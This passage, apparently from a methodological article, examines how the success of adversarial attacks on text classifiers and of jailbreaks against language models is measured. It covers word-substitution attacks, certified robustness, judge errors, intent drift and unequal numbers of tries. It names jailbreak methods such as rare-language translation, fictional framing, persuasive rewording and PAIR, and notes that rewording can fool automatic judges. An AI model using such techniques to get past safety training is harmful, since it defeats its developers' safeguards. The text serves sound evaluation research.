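| data augmentation | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| augmentation and post-processing | 3.9% | 4.4% |

With both defences, accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point. The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended below 5%, but only partly because of the defences. Hauser and colleagues had first required a minimum word similarity of 0.5 in those attacks, and this alone cut the success rate of PWWS on AG News from 65.0% to 16.4%.

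The more serious weakness is that TextFooler searched for texts that fooled the classifier without post-processing, and the researchers then checked whether the same texts still worked once post-processing was added. A real attacker would query the defended system and keep changing words until its answer changed. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such an attack to remain difficult, but they did not test it. The figures below 5% therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

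In another experiment, run without a defence, Hauser and colleagues kept TextFooler's thresholds but compared every version with the original text instead of the previous version. The attack's success rate fell to 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp. Much of the published vulnerability therefore depends on a flaw in how the attack applies its own constraint.

The title *BERT is Robust!* is still too strong. Under TFAdjusted's constraints, the attack caused BERT to misclassify 10.6% of the MR sentences it had originally classified correctly, or about 91 out of 860. Some of the changes to those sentences may be invalid, but people agreed on average that the changes preserved the meaning, so dozens of the errors are probably genuine. The strict standard of meaning also excludes relevant errors, such as a classifier's wrong answer when "neatest" replaced "dullest" in a plainly negative review.

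Morris and colleagues more carefully call models "relatively robust to current synonym substitution attacks" when changes must preserve meaning and grammar. The qualifier "current" is needed because a failed search shows only that one search method found nothing among the candidates it tried.

### Certified robustness

A stronger claim would be that no allowed combination of replacements changes the classifier's answer. Testing every combination is impossible, since the median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ of them. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers in a way that lets a program prove the claim for many texts. They were interested in robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier gets right under every allowed combination.

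An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. A proof gives a lower limit. Jia and colleagues obtain theirs with interval bound propagation, which replaces the separate versions with ranges of numbers:

1. For each word, take the vectors of all its allowed replacements and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that contains every candidate.
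2. For each layer of the classifier, calculate the lowest and highest values that its outputs could take. For a weighted sum $\sum_j a_j z_j + c$ in which each $z_j$ lies between $\ell_j$ and $u_j$, the highest value is $\sum_{a_j > 0} a_j u_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j \ell_j + c$. Swapping $u_j$ and $\ell_j$ gives the lowest.
3. If the lowest possible score for the correct label still beats the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier is right on all the versions at once.

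The ranges can be too wide. Suppose a word has the vector (1, 0), its only replacement has (0, 1), and the classifier is right whenever $x + y - 0.5$ is positive. Both words give 0.5, so the classifier is robust. But the ranges form a box that also contains (0, 0), which is not a word and gives −0.5, so the proof fails. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the classifier to improve the worst score the ranges allow, which also moved the word vectors so that the boxes became smaller.

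The next table shows results for a convolutional network on IMDB and a model that sums word vectors on SNLI. In each pair, robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under a genetic attack.

| Training method | IMDB: certified | IMDB: under attack | SNLI: certified | SNLI: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% | 2.3% | 40.5% |
| data augmentation | 0.3% | 35.2% | 7.7% | 68.5% |
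| certified training | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |

The true figure for IMDB could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2% with data augmentation, but is known to within a percentage point with certified training. The program checked 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Certified training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI.

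The guarantee covers only the replacements on the list, in this case up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word. It doesn't cover inserted words, misspellings or paraphrases. It also assumes that every listed replacement preserves the correct label. If "girl" is on the list for "kid" in an entailment task, a certified classifier may be guaranteed to give the wrong answer. Small changes in meaning add up quickly. When Jia and colleagues considered treating all neighbouring words as identical, they found that linking neighbours of neighbours put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

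*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for interval bounds on BERT, and attributes this to the bounds widening exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method certifies 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp. These figures are comparable with the ones above only if the candidate sets are the same, since a shorter list of replacements is easier to certify.

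### Does training on adversarial examples help?

In an experiment they called preliminary, Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's output to BERT's training data and raised its after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues also tried this on MR, over five random seeds, and found no significant change.

With 1,000 test sentences, each MR figure has a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 percentage points, so the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain a 7.2-point rise. But that margin does not account for variation between training runs, and Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary even between stages of the same run. A gain in a single run is therefore weak evidence against five runs that show no gain.

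The result may also depend on the dataset and the number of examples. Hauser and colleagues generated over 100,000 TextFooler examples for AG News and nearly 180,000 for Yelp, far more than the 7,382 that Morris and colleagues had for MR. They also tried using a faster attack to create new adversarial examples throughout training. The table gives TextFooler's success rate after training, with the training time in brackets.

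| Training method | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 85.0% (19 minutes) | 90.5% (32 minutes) |
| TextFooler examples added once | 56.2% (45 hours) | 95.1% (57 hours) |
| new examples throughout training | 34.5% (160 hours) | 59.5% (108 hours) |
| random replacements (their augmentation) | 52.4% (6 hours) | 29.8% (9 hours) |

Adding the examples to the training data once helped on AG News but had no effect on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the Yelp examples are weak training data because the reviews are so easy to attack. Creating examples throughout training worked best on AG News. On Yelp it did worse than random replacement, but its training had not finished. Hauser and colleagues don't report variation between seeds for these comparisons either, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

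Adversarial training also gives each altered text the label of its original. If the attack has reversed the sentiment, the classifier learns the wrong label, and a lower attack success rate afterwards may partly mean that it now ignores words it should respond to. Evaluators should therefore measure accuracy on unaltered texts and on texts whose sentiment people have deliberately reversed, as well as the new success rate.

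Invalid or clumsy examples could still be useful if training on them protected a classifier against better ones. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this for text classification, botnet detection and malware detection in their 2022 paper on unrealistic adversarial hardening. In some applications, training on unrealistic examples protected as well as training on realistic ones, but in others it brought only a limited improvement. A defender therefore has to test the hardened classifier against the realistic attack.

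Published training methods did little better on AdvGLUE. With SMART, RoBERTa's average rose from 50.21 to 53.71, but BERT's was lower, at 30.29 against 33.68. The choice of model made a much larger difference, as DeBERTa scored 27 points above BERT. Results for BERT are therefore a poor guide even to other models of its period, and a worse one to a classifier built on a recent large language model. A claim about such a classifier requires testing the attack on that classifier, with any defences it uses in place, and having people label the texts that succeed.

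## Applying the same checks to claims about fluent jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help that its developers trained it to refuse. A fluent jailbreak reads like ordinary text. Papers on jailbreaks also report an attack success rate, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this rate is the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attacks. A request often counts as a success if an automatic judge accepts any one of the answers the attack obtained.

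A claimed success can be false in more ways for a jailbreak than for a word-replacement attack, because the evaluator has three texts to compare (the original request, the reworded prompt and the model's answer) instead of two.

Just as an attack on a classifier starts from correctly labelled texts, a jailbreak's success rate should be measured only on requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined Chu and colleagues' evaluation of 17 jailbreaks. Even without a jailbreak, the judge had counted 31% to 52% of the "harmful" requests as successes, depending on the model. One of these requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

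### Does the prompt still make the original request?

Rewording can turn a request for harmful instructions into a general question that the target model is right to answer. *DARWIN* (2026) includes a strict test for this. A language model acts as a judge, comparing the original request with the reworded prompt to determine whether both seek the same assistance. A shared topic isn't enough. The request counts as changed if it shifts from causing harm to preventing it, or if only part of it is preserved. The judge must not use the original request to fill in an intention missing from the new prompt.

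*Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) uses a looser test, in which a language model sees the reworded prompt and picks the closest of 22 harmful requests, one per category. It picked the right one 86.59% of the time. The paper reports a sample of 20 prompts, but 20 right-or-wrong answers can only produce multiples of 5%. The figure fits 381 correct choices out of 440, which would be 20 templates with 22 requests each. Guessing would be right less than 5% of the time, so the rewording clearly preserved the topic. However, the test would probably miss a shift from committing fraud to detecting it, because the fraud request would still be the closest match.

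*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between sentence vectors to measure whether intent is preserved. Sentence encoders can score antonyms about as high as synonyms, so a high similarity doesn't rule out that the request's meaning was reversed.

Rewording can also damage a request without changing its topic. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite school maths problems around harmful subjects, so that another model would refuse them. As a control, they also had problems rewritten around harmless but unusual subjects such as unicorns. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of ordinary problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions, which it had no reason to refuse. The two sets may not contain exactly the same problems, but rewriting evidently lost information or made many problems harder. Without this control, an evaluator would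 attribute the whole drop to the jailbreak.

### Does the answer help?

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time. GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore designed a score that requires an answer to be useful as well as not a refusal. A judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

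$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

An answer rated 3 on one scale and 4 on the other scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An average of 0.5 over 100 requests could come from 50 perfect answers and 50 that score 0, or from 100 that each score 0.5. Later studies turned the scores into a success rate by using a cut-off of 0.5, which the original does not specify.

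Souly and colleagues compared their score and several older judging methods with human ratings. Five paid labellers rated four models' answers to 17 jailbreaks, and the median ratings gave 1,361 labelled answers. The table shows how much some of the methods overstated success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well they ranked the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Judging method | Average overstatement | Rank correlation with people |
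|---|---|---|
| no known refusal phrase in the answer | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 rates harmfulness | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation service flags the answer | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by a language model | 0.012 | 0.846 |

Looking for refusal phrases was worse than useless for ranking the jailbreaks, since it tended to put them in the wrong order. StrongREJECT has some advantage in this comparison because its developers designed it to score usefulness to an attacker, which is what the experiment measured.

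They also found that the jailbreaks best at avoiding refusals tended to lower the quality of answers. This was true even for a model without safety training and for harmless exam questions, where refusals can't explain the drop. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak} - \text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak}}$$

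Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse maths or biology questions with known answers, then tried eight jailbreaks. They measured the jailbreak tax, which is the share of a model's normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak, counting only the questions that the model did not refuse. PAIR, an attack that produces fluent prompts, had a tax as high as 91% on school maths. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of these problems, so a 91% tax leaves it with about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and a jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax.

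Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less capability when jailbroken, but newer results from Anthropic differ. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models and found an average capability loss of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 but 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which are not fluent. The other nine caused little loss on any model above Haiku 4.5.

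These results do not establish whether fluent rewording makes answers worse. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, so they did not test rewording by a language model, which may drop details from the question. They also used multiple-choice questions, which may not reveal losses in quality on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment on a multi-step task, the average loss was 40%. Evaluators should therefore measure answer quality on the model in question rather than assume that a jailbreak lowers it.

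### Was the automatic judge wrong?

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight jailbreaks with three judging methods. Each figure in the table is based on 50 requests to each of three models.

| Type of jailbreak | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
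| fictional framing | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

For one model, they read the 50 final answers to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody independently labelled the answers for the other jailbreaks, so the table doesn't show which method is right about them. No method is always the strictest, since the classifier accepted far more of the translation results than the language model did, but fewer of the results from the other jailbreaks.

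Changing the judge model can matter just as much. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used three small language models to judge whether each answer complied with the request. PAIR's success rate was 8%, 68% or 84%, depending on the judge. For an attack using persuasive prompts, it was 0%, 2% or 64%. However, each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the differences don't come from judging alone.

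In one example from Davis and colleagues, a judge counted an answer about investigating a compromised wallet as a success, though the request was about secretly mining cryptocurrency on hacked devices. To catch such cases, they have a language model read only the answer and reconstruct the request it would satisfy. In a separate query, a model picks whether this reconstruction or a similar decoy better matches the original request, or rejects both. The answer counts as a success if the reconstruction is picked in most of five such comparisons.

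This method reduced PAIR's range to between 64% and 86%, and rarely mistook a refusal for a success. But on average it could not recover the request from about 40% of the answers that people considered substantive. It is therefore better at confirming a claimed success than at showing that a jailbreak failed.

Judge errors distort a success rate in the same way as the labelling errors in the previous section, and they can make two equally safe models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50% and the same judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures for the first model, but 76% and 16% for the second.

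False acceptances matter most when real successes are rare. If a jailbreak works on 2% of requests, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, the reported success rate is 11.6% (1.8% real and 9.8% false). Only about one in six of the claimed successes is then real.

Published estimates of judge accuracy vary widely, partly because researchers sampled different answers. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 answers drawn at random from 32,491. They agreed with each other on 93.43%, and three language models agreed with them on 88.54% to 97.14%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges performed close to chance. The HarmBench judge, for instance, was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

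People in the second study read only answers that an automatic judge had accepted, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' near-chance accuracy on this selection doesn't mean they would do no better than chance on a random sample. But a success rate counts only answers that a judge accepted, so this selection is more relevant than a random sample for interpreting the rate.

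*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a better result for Llama Guard 3, one of those four judges. The judge agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five errors were false successes. The paper's chance-corrected agreement of 0.90 implies that the judge counted between 44 and 58 answers as successes, so roughly one in ten of those successes was false, about twice the error rate across all 97 answers.

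Adding more judges does not necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

A judge is a text classifier, and rewording can fool it too. *D-Judge* (2026) builds pairs of answers that an entailment model classifies as equivalent but that receive different harmfulness scores. A harmless answer that a judge accepts as a successful jailbreak resembles a second-order example, because the error is in the evaluation, not the model under attack. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) therefore tests judges on restyled and deliberately altered answers, and reports false acceptances and false rejections separately.

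### Did rival methods get the same number of tries?

Comparisons of word-replacement attacks were misleading until researchers gave the attacks equal constraints. For jailbreaks, the number of tries matters as much as any limit on wording. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first could use the best of 392 answers per request and the second had only one. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time.

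They also put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each. The judge accepted at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The best of Chu and colleagues' 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge. A new jailbreak should therefore have to beat repeated plain requests.

Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks, repeated rewording and fictional framing, under different limits on the number of tries. Rewording was 32 percentage points ahead when it was allowed up to 25 answers and fictional framing only one. When each was allowed at most five, rewording was 50 points behind. But they also reduced the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the reversal isn't due to the number of answers alone.

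More tries also give the judge more chances to wrongly accept an answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted answers that people confirmed.

Testing a claim that a jailbreak is better because it is fluent requires comparing attacks under the same fluency limit. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) set such a limit, and the success rates of attacks not adapted to it fell to about zero.

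### Did people confirm a sample?

Checking a random sample of claimed successes shows how many are false, but not how many real successes the judge missed. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge counted far fewer harmless answers as successes than Llama Guard did, but it also agreed with people less often. People should therefore check some of the claimed failures too.

What labellers' approval means depends on their instructions. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated whether the model had complied, regardless of whether its information was correct. Correcting a success rate with these labels removes the judge's errors but still counts useless answers as successes. Checking whether dangerous information is correct takes expertise, so Nikolić and colleagues used maths and biology questions instead. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer well in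 under an hour.

### What does not carry over

Whether a model should have refused a request depends on the provider's policy and the situation, so there is no fixed label to preserve, as there is for a film review in a dataset. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that LLM judges largely apply a built-in standard of what is unsafe even when their instructions set a different one. When a judge and a person disagree, they may therefore be applying different policies. The evaluator has to write down what counts as success and check that both the judge and the people apply that definition.

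A jailbreak attacker reads the answer themselves, whereas a phishing email has to convince somebody else. The attacker knows what they wanted, so they can discard a bad answer and try again. Preserving the prompt's meaning matters only because it helps them get the answer they want. If the reworded prompt literally asks for something else but the answer still supplies what the attacker wanted, the jailbreak worked. The final check should therefore compare the answer with the original request. The attacker may still fail to notice a wrong answer, especially if they asked because they didn't know the subject.

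Fluency helps an attacker avoid detection only if a filter or a person inspects the prompt. If a filter measures perplexity, the prompt has to pass that filter, whether or not people find it natural.

### An invented tally

Suppose a paper tests 125 requests that the model refuses when asked plainly. The paper's judge counts 100 successes, a rate of 80%. People then read all 100 prompts and answers. They decide whether each prompt still makes the original request and, separately, how well the answer serves the prompt the model received.

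| | Refusal or off-topic answer (judge error) | Attempts to help but is useless | Useful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt keeps the request | 14 | 19 | 49 | 82 |
| Prompt changes the request | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 24 | 56 | 100 |

Removing the 18 changed requests, 14 of the 20 judge errors and 19 of the 24 useless answers leaves 49 successes out of 125 requests, or 39%. The other 6 judge errors and 5 useless answers are already counted among the changed requests, so subtracting them again would give an incorrect total of 38 successes.

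The seven useful answers to changed requests are the easiest to overlook, because the model helped and the judge recognised that it had. The tally excludes them from the successes on the assumption that none contains what the original request asked for. Any that did would count as successes again.

People should also read the 25 answers that the judge rejected. If two of them are useful answers to the original request, the total rises to 51 and the corrected success rate to 41%.
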